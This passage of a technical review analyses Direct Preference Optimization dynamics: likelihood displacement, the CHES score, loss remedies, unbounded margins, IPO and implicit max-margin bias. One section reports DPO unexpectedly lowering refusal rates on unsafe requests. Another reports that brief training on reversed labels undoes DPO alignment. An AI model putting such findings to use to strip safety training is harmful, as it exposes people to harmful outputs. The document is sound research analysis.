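| Change in log-probability with free logits | +0.60 | −1.40 | −0.40 |

The changes are rates, with the common factor β·σ(−m) left out. When h moves, the probability-weighted average logit change is −0.85. Subtracting this average from each token's logit change gives the fourth row. "No" loses probability even though its margin over "Never" grows, and "Yes" gains because its vector points away from both. When the logits can change independently, training on the same pair raises the probability of "No" and lowers that of "Yes".

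This example holds the unembeddings fixed, which changes the result. The probabilities in the table imply that h is about (0.55, 3.30), with a squared length of about 11.2. If the unembeddings also train, as they do in the theorem, the second term adds 0.6 × 11.2 = 6.7 to the rate for "No", which then rises. For "No" to fall despite this term, h would have to move about 45 times as fast as it does in the free-parameter model. In a real network, h depends on the parameters of every layer below the output, so its speed depends on the architecture, which the theory leaves out. The theorem therefore gives the direction of the geometry's effect but does not determine whether y⁺ will fall in a particular model.

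### Longer responses and the CHES score

In longer responses, the model uses the same output layer at every position, so a push at one position carries over to others. Razin and colleagues prove that each combination of a position k in y⁺ and a position k′ in y⁻ contributes

−α · (h_k · h_k′), with α = (e_k − π_k) · (e_k′ − π_k′),

to the growth of log π(y⁺|x). Here e_k marks the token that occurs at position k, and π_k is the model's prediction there. Combinations of two positions within y⁺ contribute in the same way but with a plus sign.

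Squeezing can contribute to displacement, but only when the updates that lower y⁻ carry over strongly enough to the contexts of y⁺. Suppose that at one position in each response the model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and that y⁺ contains the second token and y⁻ the third. Then α is 0.715. Lowering the third token's probability in y⁻ raises the first token's. If the hidden embeddings at the two positions are similar, the same update also raises the first token's probability in y⁺ and lowers the second's. One such position in y⁻ isn't enough to cause a net fall, because the update that raises y⁺ has a coefficient of 1.715 at its own position. With identical embeddings, three such positions in y⁻ would outweigh that update in the output layer.

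On average, more than 69% of the α coefficients were positive in the models and datasets that Razin and colleagues examined. They therefore set all of them to 1, which gives the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = H⁺·H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²,

where H⁺ and H⁻ are the sums of the hidden embeddings over all positions in each response. The formula has the same form as g⁺·g⁻ − ‖g⁺‖², the quantity that determines whether y⁺ falls, with summed embeddings in place of gradients. A higher score predicts more displacement. Computing it takes one forward pass over the dataset.

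The score depends on the lengths of the responses. Nearly all hidden embeddings in current models have positive inner products with one another (over 99% for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback), so extra tokens in y⁻ raise the score. If every embedding were the same unit vector, a 100-token preferred response and a 150-token rejected one would score 5,000, and swapping the lengths would give −7,500. A normalised version replaces the sums with averages and gives zero in both cases.

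Training on other pairs can further lower the probability of the preferred response, y⁺. For single-token responses, Razin and colleagues show that a pair from another prompt usually has this effect if y⁺ is the rejected token there. A pair can also have this effect without contradicting the current one. Suppose "No" is the preferred answer to the current prompt, and the model already assigns "Yes" a higher probability than "Sure" on that prompt. If the other pair prefers "Yes" to "Sure", training on it also raises the probability of "Yes" on the current prompt, and some of that probability comes from "No".

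*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a similar result from an experiment on 64 prompts. One training step on a single preference pair raised the probability of the preferred response and of others with a similar meaning, and hardly affected unrelated ones. When training used many pairs, their gradients interfered with each other, which the paper suggests as a possible cause of likelihood displacement.

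### What happened in trained models

Razin and colleagues first looked for displacement in a setting that excluded most of the earlier explanations. In each run, they trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B or Llama-3-8B for 100 steps on a single prompt, with one preferred token and one rejected token. The prompt asked whether the model would make a given statement. The preferred token's probability fell by between 0.21 and 0.96, averaged over runs. Such drops also occurred in models that had not undergone supervised fine-tuning.

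Each of these figures is the largest drop between any two steps of a run, and the preferred token often gained a lot of probability before that drop. In four of the six combinations of model and token pair in the main results, the preferred token was on average more likely after 100 steps than at the start, so these cases would not count as displacement under the before-and-after definition.

The shift to an opposite meaning was also brief. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 after five steps. By step 25, "Yes" was no longer among the tokens that had gained the most probability, and most of the probability had gone to variants of "no" with a leading space.

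Razin and colleagues tested CHES on ordinary preference data from UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm. They ranked the pairs by CHES score, took a subset of 512 pairs around each of five percentiles, and trained a model on each subset for one epoch. On UltraFeedback, the change in the preferred responses' log-probability decreased with every step up in score, from a gain in the lowest-scoring subset to the largest loss in the highest. Preferred responses rarely lost log-probability in subsets chosen by edit distance or by the similarity of the last hidden embeddings.

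This is good evidence that CHES predicts displacement, but weaker evidence that embedding similarity causes it. The experiment used the version of the score without length normalisation, and high-scoring pairs tended to have longer rejected responses. In one example, the preferred response had 268 tokens and the rejected one had 564. Neither of the two alternative measures was the difference in length, so it is unclear how much CHES adds beyond a simple token count.

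DPO can make a model refuse fewer unsafe requests even when the training data favours refusals. Razin and colleagues had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each generate two responses to unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of requests that a model should refuse. They used a judge model to rank refusals above compliance and a reward model to break ties. The models already refused most requests, so for more than 70% of prompts both responses were refusals. Training on these pairs with DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma, with similar drops on test prompts.

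All the pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer favoured the refusal, yet the models became more willing to comply. Training only on pairs of two refusals had this effect, and so did training only on pairs of two harmful answers. These two types of pair also tended to have high normalised CHES scores.

How far the preferred response's probability falls may depend on the training set-up, since Razin and colleagues chose the largest learning rate that still reduced the loss.

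### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to remove the pairs that cause the problem. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of SORRY-Bench pairs with the lowest normalised CHES scores, and this raised refusal rates more than adding a supervised term did. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more.

The training set had about 370 pairs, so the 5% subset had about 18. With a batch size of 32, one epoch on 18 pairs is a single update, compared with about 12 on the full set. Less training could explain why refusals did not fall, but not why they rose. The comparison did not include a random subset of the same size, which would have separated the effect of the score from the effect of less training.

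Independent tests of CHES are hard to find. The nearest is in Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026): *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* tested a different filter, which dropped UltraFeedback pairs whose log-probabilities under the reference policy differed by 3 or less. This filter measures how close the two probabilities are, which may have little to do with how similar the responses are. On the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, it changed the length-adjusted win rate by at most 0.4 points, raising it for two Llama models and lowering it for two Mistral models. The unadjusted win rate changed by less than 0.7 points, rising for one model of each family and falling for the other.

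The discarded pairs still contained useful information. Chen and colleagues then tried random changes to the output layer and moved the model towards those that made the preferred responses in these pairs more probable and the rejected ones less probable. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 32.9% to 35.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but the instruction-tuned Mistral model's win rate on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, fell from 14.2% to 10.5%. The method also takes a lot of computation, with 1,600 to 1,800 trial changes per step.

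Other remedies keep all the pairs and change the loss:

- A supervised term adds −λ·log π_θ(y⁺|x), which pushes directly towards the preferred response.
- DPO-Positive subtracts β·λ·log[π_ref(y⁺|x)/π_θ(y⁺|x)] from the margin, but only while y⁺ is less likely than under the reference policy.
- DPO-Shift multiplies the implicit reward of y⁻ by a number f between 0 and 1, which weakens the push away from it.

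How strong each change must be depends on the overlap ρ. The table gives the condition under which one small step on one pair no longer lowers the probability of y⁺. The example is the "No" and "Never" case with only h moving, where ρ = 4. The value for the supervised term assumes that β = 0.1 and that training is just starting.

| Remedy | y⁺ stops falling when | Value in the example | Main cost |
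|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised term | λ ≥ β·σ(−m)·(ρ − 1) | λ ≥ 0.15 | Keeps pushing towards y⁺ even if better responses exist |
| DPO-Positive | λ ≥ ρ − 1 | λ ≥ 3 | Resists any fall below the reference, even a desirable one |
| DPO-Shift | f ≤ 1/ρ | f ≤ 0.25 | Gives up some of the reward margin |

At these thresholds, all three remedies move h in the same direction, 4g⁺ − g⁻. "No" then keeps its probability, but "Yes" still gains the probability that "Never" loses, so preventing displacement doesn't determine which other responses gain probability.

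The altered losses also weaken the link with RLHF. In the original derivation, β·log Z(x) cancels only because both responses have the same weight. DPO-Shift leaves a remainder of (1 − f)·β·log Z(x), so its minimum is generally no longer π*, the optimal policy under the RLHF objective. DPO-Positive has a similar problem whenever its penalty is active, and the supervised term moves the minimum towards the preferred responses in the dataset.

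In the SORRY-Bench experiment, the supervised term prevented the drop in refusals after Razin and colleagues had tuned λ for each model. The developers of the Polish language model Bielik tried DPO and several alternatives, and appear to have settled on DPO-Positive, according to the *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025). The report recommends DPO-Positive particularly for pairs with a small edit distance, although edit distance did not predict displacement in the tests by Razin and colleagues.

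Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, calculated how a single step of their method differs from one of DPO. The log-probability of y⁺ changes by an extra amount proportional to (1 − f)·g⁺·g⁻, and a smoothed version of margin accuracy by one proportional to (1 − f)·(g⁺·g⁻ − ‖g⁻‖²). The formulas are exact to first order only while both methods give the pair the same weight, as they do at the start. On UltraFeedback test pairs with a fine-tuned Llama 3-8B, the extra change in log-probability was positive for 71.4% of pairs and the extra change in margin accuracy was negative for 81.7%. Most pairs therefore showed the expected trade-off, and Yang and colleagues recommend keeping f close to 1 to limit the loss of margin. However, this would not stop the log-probability of y⁺ from falling in a case like the example, where f must be 0.25 or less.

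Jian and colleagues instead combine DPO with supervised training and add a penalty whenever g⁻ is longer than g⁺. If g⁺ is at least as long as g⁻, ρ cannot exceed 1, so to first order a step on that pair cannot lower the probability of y⁺. This condition is stricter than necessary, because gradients at right angles cause no displacement whatever their lengths.

Jian and colleagues also claim that when y⁺ becomes less likely, probability moves mainly to the response that was already most likely. The theorem by Razin and colleagues does not guarantee this. A token's gain depends on the direction of its unembedding vector, and even the most likely token loses probability if that vector points the wrong way. Jian and colleagues tested their claim on the question "11 × 12 = ?". The most likely answer gained probability as predicted, but so did the preferred answers, so the test did not involve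 displacement.

### When displacement does no harm

The RLHF objective can require the preferred response to lose probability. The optimal policy π* lowers the probability of any response whose reward is below β·log Z(x), and a response can win its comparison with a reward below that level. Suppose the reference policy gives y⁺ a probability of 0.02, y⁻ 0.04 and all other responses together 0.94. Let their rewards be 0, −0.1 and 0.1, with β = 0.1. Under π*, the probability of y⁺ falls to about 0.008 because most other responses have higher rewards, so a remedy that held it at 0.02 would make the policy worse under the RLHF objective.

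Successful DPO runs suggest that displacement is often benign in general instruction following, as Razin and colleagues acknowledge. Yang and colleagues found that DPO on UltraFeedback lowered the average log-probability of both preferred and rejected responses on test data. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, DPO on the same dataset raised the length-adjusted win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 24.1% to 32.6%. These were separate runs, so they don't show that a single model both lost probability on preferred responses and improved. But an open-ended prompt has many good answers, and a model can shift probability from one to another without getting worse.

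When only a few responses are correct, as in mathematics, most of the probability that leaves the preferred response is likely to go to wrong answers. By 2024, several teams had found that DPO tended to lower scores on mathematics and reasoning benchmarks, and Razin and colleagues interpret these results as catastrophic displacement.

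## Where training leads if it continues for a long time

The DPO loss on a pair, −log σ(m), keeps falling toward zero as the margin m grows, but never reaches it. A training step can therefore always lower the loss on a pair that the model already gets right. If no training pairs conflict, nothing in the loss stops the margins from growing.

### Margins without a limit

Take one pair, train with very small steps, and suppose that the gradients g⁺ and g⁻ of the two log-probabilities stay constant. The margin then follows

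dm/dt = κ·σ(−m), with κ = β²·‖g⁺ − g⁻‖².

If the margin m starts at zero, it satisfies m + e^m = κt + 1. It reaches 1 when κt is 2.7, 5 when κt is about 150, and 10 when κt is about 22,000. Each further unit of margin takes roughly e times as long as the one before, but the margin grows without bound.

The same happens with many pairs if a single change to the parameters would raise every margin at once, a condition known as linear separability. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) gives a short proof for linear classifiers. The inner product of the separating direction with the gradient of the loss is a sum to which every example contributes a negative term. The gradient therefore cannot be zero, and the loss has no minimum at any finite setting of the weights. With a small enough step size, gradient descent drives the loss to zero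 while every margin goes to infinity.

Large models probably meet the condition easily. If the differences g⁺ − g⁻ for the n training pairs are linearly independent, some parameter change raises all n margins by 1, to first order. Independence is plausible in a model with billions of parameters, because the parameters usually far outnumber the training pairs. Contradictory labels are an exception, because when two raters disagree about the same pair, no parameter change can raise both margins.

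### Why β stops restraining the solution

If y⁺ wins a share p of comparisons with y⁻, the ideal margin is log(p/(1−p)). At p = 0.8, the ideal policy's probability ratio of y⁺ to y⁻ is 4 times the reference policy's if β = 1, and about a million times if β = 0.1.

At p = 1 the ideal margin is infinite, and the ideal policy gives y⁻ zero probability at every β. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, by Azar and colleagues, identifies this as the point where the KL penalty becomes ineffective. Giving a response zero probability adds only a finite amount to the KL divergence. If the reference policy splits its probability evenly between two responses, dropping one of them adds log 2, or about 0.69. No finite β makes the resulting penalty outweigh an infinite reward gap.

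This can happen when real preferences are not unanimous, because the loss depends on the labels in the dataset. With one label per pair, the observed win rate is always 0 or 1. Even with three independent raters and a true win rate of 0.8, all three agree 52% of the time.

Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF suffers less from this problem in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite. DPO has no separate reward model to regularise, so early stopping has to keep its implicit rewards finite instead. This difference is compatible with the proof by Swamy and colleagues that the two methods have the same optima, since that proof assumes exact optimisation.

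In a simulation with three responses, a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had moved essentially all probability to a at every regularisation strength tested. Azar and colleagues also say that DPO removes any response that never wins. This is true if the response loses at least once. However, the dataset they print for the experiment doesn't compare the third response with any other, so it cannot produce the result they describe.

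*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument to many pairs. If each response has its own parameter and appears in only one pair, every minimiser of the DPO loss has infinite margins, whatever β is. The minimisers include any policy that gives the rejected responses zero probability and the preferred ones some probability, however small. Such a policy can place nearly all its probability on responses that appear in none of the pairs. Fisch and colleagues conclude that β can slow the approach to such a policy but cannot change where training leads.

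That result describes all minimisers, but gradient descent reaches only some of them. If each response has its own logit, the probability ends up on preferred responses. Fisch and colleagues show that shared parameters can produce a much worse outcome, using a bag-of-words model, which gives each word a score regardless of word order.

Suppose such a model has four equally likely words, and the rater prefers "the cat sat" to "the dog sat". Training raises the score of "cat" and lowers that of "dog" by the same amount. The probability of the preferred sentence rises from 1.6% to 2.2%, then falls. When the score of "cat" has risen by 2, the preferred sentence has a probability of 0.9%, and "cat cat cat" has a probability of 47%. When it has risen by 5, the probabilities are 0.004% and 96%. The margin between the preferred and rejected sentences grows steadily throughout. This is an extreme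 case of parameter sharing, because a real language model takes account of word order.

### IPO and its finite target

Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the log-odds function, which has no upper limit. They define a family of objectives that maximise the average of some function of the win probability, minus the KL penalty. Under Bradley–Terry, choosing the log-odds gives RLHF and DPO. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses the win probability itself, which cannot exceed 1. For labelled pairs, its loss is

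L_IPO = E[ ( log [ π_θ(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x) ] − log [ π_θ(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x) ] − 1/(2β) )² ].

IPO's coefficient, written τ in the original paper, plays the role of β. Multiplied by β, the target for the log-ratio difference becomes a reward margin of 1/2, and the loss pulls back any pair that overshoots it. If raters label one pair repeatedly and prefer y⁺ in a fraction p of the labels, the margin that minimises the loss is p − 1/2.

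| Share of comparisons won by y⁺ | DPO's ideal margin | IPO's ideal margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.49 |
| 1 | Infinite | 0.50 |

β now matters even when labels are unanimous. With two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy, and one that always wins, IPO's optimum gives the winner 62% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1. DPO's gives it 100% in both cases.

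A finite target leaves other problems in place. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) observes that, with one label per pair, IPO sets the same target for a marginal preference as for an overwhelming one. Chen and colleagues show that a pair can have zero IPO loss and still be in the wrong order if the reference policy favours y⁻ strongly enough. At β = 0.1, this happens when the reference policy makes y⁻ more than e^5 (about 148) times as likely as y⁺, which is a small ratio for responses of several hundred tokens.

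Likelihood displacement also remains possible. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO bounds the ratio of the two responses' probabilities but not either probability itself. A third response that never appears in the comparisons can have any probability without changing the loss. Azar and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix, and their proof of a unique optimum assumes that the data cover every response the reference policy can produce.

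Fisch and colleagues found that adding a consistent comparison can shrink the reward gap that IPO learns. If the data contain only the preferences for c over b and b over a, IPO places c one unit of reward above a. Adding the preference for c over a reduces that gap to two-thirds of a unit, even though it is further evidence for c. Two-thirds is the exact optimum of IPO's original objective when all three pairs are equally common, so the error lies in the larger gap learned from the incomplete data.

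Fisch and colleagues prefer to train an explicit reward model and fit each pair's margin to its reward gap, so every pair has its own finite target. They tested this on PaLM-2-XS, a small Google model from 2023, using summarisation data in which they controlled how often the longer summary won. Their method beat both DPO and IPO when longer summaries won at most half the training pairs, which goes against the labels' general tendency to favour longer summaries. The gain was small on dialogue data with no artificially added bias, where a version with several reward models won 65.8% of comparisons with the supervised model and DPO won 64.2%.

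### The maximum-margin direction

Even if the parameters keep moving away from their starting point, the direction of their movement can converge. For linear classifiers on separable data, Soudry and colleagues proved that the weights grow like ŵ·log t, where ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. This vector is the maximum-margin solution found by support vector machines. Late in training, an example with margin m has a weight of about e^(−m) in the gradient, so the examples with the smallest margins contribute nearly all of the gradient.

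Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, apply this theorem to DPO. They assume that the model's gradients stay as they were at the start, as in the neural tangent kernel approximation. Each margin is then linear in the parameter change Δθ:

m_i ≈ ⟨Φ_i, Δθ⟩, with Φ_i = β·(g_i⁺ − g_i⁻).

No constant appears because every margin starts at zero. DPO has become logistic regression on the gradient differences Φ_i, and under gradient flow

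Δθ(T) = Σ A_i(T)·Φ_i, with A_i(T) = ∫ σ(−m_i) dt from 0 to T.

A_i is the total weight that pair i has received. If the pairs are separable, the direction of Δθ converges to the unit vector u* that maximises the smallest value of ⟨u*, Φ_i⟩, written γ. u* is a weighted sum of the Φ_i of the support pairs, all of which have ⟨u*, Φ_i⟩ = γ.

An example with two pairs shows how slow the convergence can be. Their gradient differences are at right angles and have lengths 1 and 0.1, so each margin follows the single-pair formula, with κ equal to 1 for the first pair and 0.01 for the second.

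| Time | Margin of the first pair | Margin of the second pair | Ratio of second to first | Second pair's share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 53% |
| 100 | 4.57 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 4.57 | 0.50 | 98% |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 9.21 | 0.67 | 98.5% |
| Limit | Infinite | Infinite | 1 | 99% |

The ratio of the two margins approaches 1, but it exceeds 0.9 only after a time of about 10^20. The weight concentrates early on the pair that is harder to learn. Both pairs are support pairs, so concentrated weight does not by itself mean that few pairs determine the limit.

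### How sparse the update is

Sasaki and Sato use the maximum-margin result to explain why DPO seems to change only a small part of a model. They claim the update is sparse in two ways, in that few preference pairs determine it and each pair affects few parameters.

For the number of support pairs, |SV|, they prove a bound. Adding up ⟨u*, Φ_i⟩ over the support pairs gives |SV|·γ, which cannot exceed the length of the sum of their Φ_i. That length is at most √(|SV|·λ_max), where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix K of inner products ⟨Φ_i, Φ_j⟩. Squaring and rearranging gives

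|SV| ≤ λ_max / γ².

The proof is correct, but the bound on the number of support pairs is trivial. All n training pairs satisfy ⟨u*, Φ_i⟩ ≥ γ, so the squares of these inner products sum to at least nγ². Because u* is a unit vector, this sum is also at most λ_max. The bound λ_max/γ² is therefore at least n, which the number of support pairs cannot exceed anyway.

This also casts doubt on the numerical check. For 100 pairs, Sasaki and Sato report ratios of 14.6 for GPT-2 Small and 11.3 for GPT-2 Medium, and infer at most 14 and 11 support pairs. Correctly computed ratios would be 100 or more. Dividing K by the number of pairs or squaring a negative smallest margin could produce values this small.

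The number of support pairs therefore depends on the data. If all the Φ_i are at right angles to each other, every pair is a support pair, because no other pair's update can raise its margin. Unrelated prompts in a very large model could come close to this case.

The claim about parameters, that each Φ_i has few non-zero entries, is a separate assumption and does not follow from the loss. Sasaki and Sato argue that the two responses often share tokens, whose gradients cancel in the difference, but they accept that the effect may vanish for responses with nothing in common. The cancellation is exact only until the responses diverge.

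In the five models measured, from GPT-2 Small to Gemma-2-9B, 91–95% of the entries in a representative Φ_i were near zero, compared with 4–20% for the gradient of supervised fine-tuning. Φ_i includes the factor β and the supervised gradient does not, so a small β alone would widen the gap if the cut-off for "near zero" were fixed. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, also rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient, so a parameter with a tiny gradient can move about as far as one with a large gradient.

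The weights A_i are easier to measure because they depend only on the margins. If 1,000 pairs had equal weights, the top 100 would account for 10% of the total weight.

| Model and data | After 1 epoch | Later | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, Anthropic-HH | 10.9% | 28.8% (epoch 100) | 39.6% (epoch 1,000) |
| GPT-2 Medium, Anthropic-HH | 11.0% | 32.3% (epoch 100) | 43.7% (epoch 1,000) |
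| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | 11.8% | 41.8% (epoch 2) | 52.5% (epoch 3) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | 11.2% | 39.9% (epoch 2) | 43.8% (epoch 3) |

The weight concentrates, as the logistic loss predicts for any dataset in which some pairs are harder than others. But roughly half of it still lies outside the top 10%, even after 1,000 epochs. In the larger models, the share in the top 10% jumps surprisingly fast, from 12% to 42% in one epoch. For a running total to rise that much, the average weight during the first epoch must have been about 0.2 or less, although every weight starts at 0.5. Either these models fitted nearly all the pairs very quickly, or the table does not show a simple running total.

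Sasaki and Sato report a practical finding that doesn't depend on the bound. They trained GPT-2 Medium separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, then merged the resulting models by adding their parameter changes. The merged DPO model scored about 0.03 lower on each task than the separate models, while the merged supervised model scored 0.10 to 0.11 lower.

### Rates of convergence and runs of one to three epochs

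For gradient descent with a fixed step size on separable data, Soudry and colleagues showed that the loss falls like 1/t, but the distance to the maximum-margin direction falls only like 1/log t. Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, improved the margin's convergence rate to log t/√t by increasing the step size as the gradient shrinks.

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, obtained a rate for DPO that looks much faster. They assume log-linear policies, π_θ(y|x) ∝ exp(θ·ψ(x,y)), with fixed features ψ. The normalising sum cancels within each pair, so DPO is exactly logistic regression here and needs no approximation. After t steps on the full dataset, the squared distance to the best parameters, counted only along directions in which the paired responses differ, is at most of order

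(1/β)·(1 − β/n)^t.

The exponential rate also assumes that θ stays within a ball of fixed radius. Nika and colleagues move θ back into the ball after any step that takes it outside, so it can't diverge to infinity. On separable data, the best parameters then lie on the surface of the ball, and the size of the margins depends on the radius chosen. The rate also isn't fast in absolute terms. With 1,000 pairs and β = 0.1, the bound shrinks by a factor of e every 10,000 steps, so it shrinks by less than 1% over three epochs at a batch size of 32, which is about 94 steps.

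The choice of optimiser can change the solution that training converges to. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) studies linear classifiers on a structured family of datasets. On these datasets, full-batch Adam converges to a maximum-margin solution that measures length by the largest coordinate, whereas Adam on one example at a time converges to the one that uses ordinary Euclidean length. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, proved that the learning-rate schedule matters too. In deep linear networks with more than two layers and a constant learning rate, the final direction under Adam depends on the starting point, and no single convex measure of length explains the direction in every run. The loss also falls exponentially, so margins grow in proportion to time rather than to its logarithm.

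In Sasaki and Sato's experiment with GPT-2 Medium, the gap between the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected responses appears to have grown faster than logarithmically. The average gap was 11.7 after one epoch, 54.0 after 100 and 128.6 after 1,000. Logarithmic growth would have added half as much in the second interval as in the first, but the gap grew by 42 in the first and 75 in the second. The run may not have reached its limiting behaviour by epoch 100, or the fixed-gradient approximation may have failed. The use of the Adam optimiser is another possible explanation. The log-probability of the preferred responses fell throughout, from −247 to −308.

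Bao (2026), in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, proved that a linear classifier roughly aligns with the maximum-margin direction long before the 1/log t rate would suggest. With examples scaled to length at most 1, the proof typically guarantees a cosine of about √γ. If γ is 0.03, the guaranteed cosine is only 0.17, so most of the update could still point elsewhere.

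The maximum-margin limit describes a single epoch poorly. After one pass, the top 10% of pairs held 11–12% of the weight in all four models, so all pairs had contributed about equally. In the linear approximation, such an update points almost along the unweighted average of the Φ_i, including those of easy pairs. Second and third epochs on the same pairs shift the weight towards hard pairs, perhaps quickly, judging by these measurements. The lack of a finite minimum matters earlier in training than the limiting direction, because from the first step onwards only the learning rate, β and the stopping time determine how far the model drifts.

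## What a short training run guarantees on new comparisons

Most DPO runs last one to three epochs, so a useful guarantee about them has to hold after a finite number of steps. Shawn Im and Yixuan Li have published two such analyses, which track each reward margin from its starting value of zero. Purely statistical bounds don't account for the path training takes. Im and Li's theorems cover a simplified model in which every response is a single token and only the output layer is trained, so the hidden embedding of each prompt stays fixed.

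### Separation and learning speed

Im and Li (2024), in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, asked why DPO teaches a model some behaviours faster than others. They used Anthropic's 2022 persona dataset. For a trait such as agreeableness, it contains 500 statements that fit the trait and 500 that conflict with it. Each prompt asks whether the model would say one of these statements. The preferred answer is "Yes" for statements that fit the trait and "No" for the others.

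Let b be the mean embedding of the fitting statements minus the mean embedding of the conflicting ones. Its length measures how far apart the two groups are, which Im and Li call distinguishability. Every pair has weight one half at the start, so the first step changes the output layer W by

ΔW = (ηβ/4) · (e_Yes − e_No) · bᵀ,

where e_Yes and e_No mark the two tokens. The average margin rises from zero to (ηβ²/4)·‖b‖². If one behaviour's statements are twice as far apart as another's, its margins at first grow four times as fast.

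For later steps, Im and Li prove that W moves by at most 6ηβt times the separation in t steps. This upper limit alone can't show that well-separated behaviours are learned faster, but the proof of another theorem includes a lower limit, also proportional to the separation, for behaviours whose embeddings vary little.

The guarantees about the resulting classifier are much weaker. One theorem guarantees a rise in the cosine similarity between the model's decision boundary and the ideal direction b, but the guaranteed rise is never more than 0.0064 over the number of steps the theorem allows. The accuracy theorem covers only embeddings that extend at least a certain distance along b. Unless the boundary was already perfect, this distance exceeds the proof's upper limit on the length of any embedding, so no example qualifies and the theorem guarantees nothing about accuracy.

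The experiments better support the claim about speed. Im and Li trained Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023, on five behaviours with different degrees of separation. When they trained only the output layer, its weights changed roughly in proportion to the number of steps. For better-separated behaviours, the weights changed faster and the loss fell faster. The same pattern held when they trained the whole model for one epoch, at values of β from 0.001 to 1, and again on Mistral-7B.

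### Which behaviours come first

When a dataset mixes several behaviours, the first update follows the average of their b vectors, b̄. The average margin of behaviour i then rises by (ηβ²/4)·(b̄·b_i). Im and Li rescale this product and call it the behaviour's priority level.

Suppose two behaviours have b₁ = (2, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), so that their average is b̄ = (1, 0.5). The dot products of b₁ and b₂ with b̄ are 2 and 0.5, so the model at first learns the first behaviour four times as fast as the second. Training on each behaviour alone would give 4 and 1, so mixing them halves both speeds. If b₂ were (−1, 0) instead, the average would be (0.5, 0), and the first step would lower the second behaviour's margins.

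Im and Li trained Llama-2-7B on pairs of behaviours simultaneously. One pair, risk-seeking and a persona that only pretends to care about helping people, had very different priority levels, and the loss on the higher-priority behaviour fell much faster. For a pair with similar priority levels, the two losses fell at almost the same rate.

The order in which the model learns behaviours depends on how it represents the statements, not on how much developers care about each behaviour. A short run could therefore leave an important preference only partly learned. But the formula covers only the first step. As the margins of the faster behaviour grow, its pairs lose weight in the gradient, and the slower behaviour gets a larger share of later updates.

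### Training on reversed labels

Full fine-tuning also moves the embeddings. Im and Li found that the embeddings of fitting and conflicting statements were further apart after DPO than before, relative to their spread. The formula for the first step therefore implies that a second round of training on the same statements should start faster than the first, even with the labels reversed.

In one experiment, researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers, then trained both the original model and the DPO-trained model on the swapped data. The loss fell faster for the DPO-trained model, with both Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. They repeated the test with Llama-2-7B on Anthropic-HH, using LoRA, which trains small additional matrices instead of all the weights. Within 100 steps, the gap between the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected responses had returned to about its level in the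 original model.

The Anthropic-HH result shows how little training it takes to undo this kind of DPO alignment, but the DPO-trained model's faster fall in loss doesn't establish Im and Li's conclusion that aligned models are more vulnerable to misuse. If the reference policy is the model at the start of each run, as is usual, the loss measures change from that starting point, and the DPO-trained model starts further from the reversed preferences. By the time it reaches the original model's starting point, the original model has already had up to 100 steps of reversed training.

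### How one pair changes another's margin

In *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, Im and Li (2025) turned from the speed of learning to accuracy on new comparisons. The paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference, and an earlier version circulated in 2024 as *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*.

The analysis starts from the margin of one training pair. Let h_i be the embedding of prompt i, and let e_i⁺ and e_i⁻ mark its preferred and rejected tokens. Both tokens follow the same prompt, so the softmax normaliser cancels in their probability ratio, and the margin is

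m_i = β · (e_i⁺ − e_i⁻)ᵀ · ΔW · h_i.

Under gradient flow on N pairs, the output layer changes at the rate

dW/dt = (β/N) · Σ σ(−m_i) · (e_i⁺ − e_i⁻) · h_iᵀ.

Multiplying by β·(e_j⁺ − e_j⁻)ᵀ on the left and by h_j on the right gives the rate for the margin of pair j:

dm_j/dt = (β²/N) · Σ σ(−m_i) · [ (e_j⁺ − e_j⁻)·(e_i⁺ − e_i⁻) ] · [ h_j·h_i ].

The first bracket compares the responses. It is 2 if the two pairs prefer and reject the same tokens, −2 if they have opposite preferences, and 0 if they have no token in common. The second bracket compares the prompts. Training on pair i raises the margin of pair j when the two brackets have the same sign. The equation also holds when pair j is not in the training set, so a result about training pairs can carry over to new ones.

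Only the weights σ(−m_i) change during training, and they depend only on the margins. The margins therefore form a closed system of equations, and the two brackets for all pairs are enough to bound every margin.

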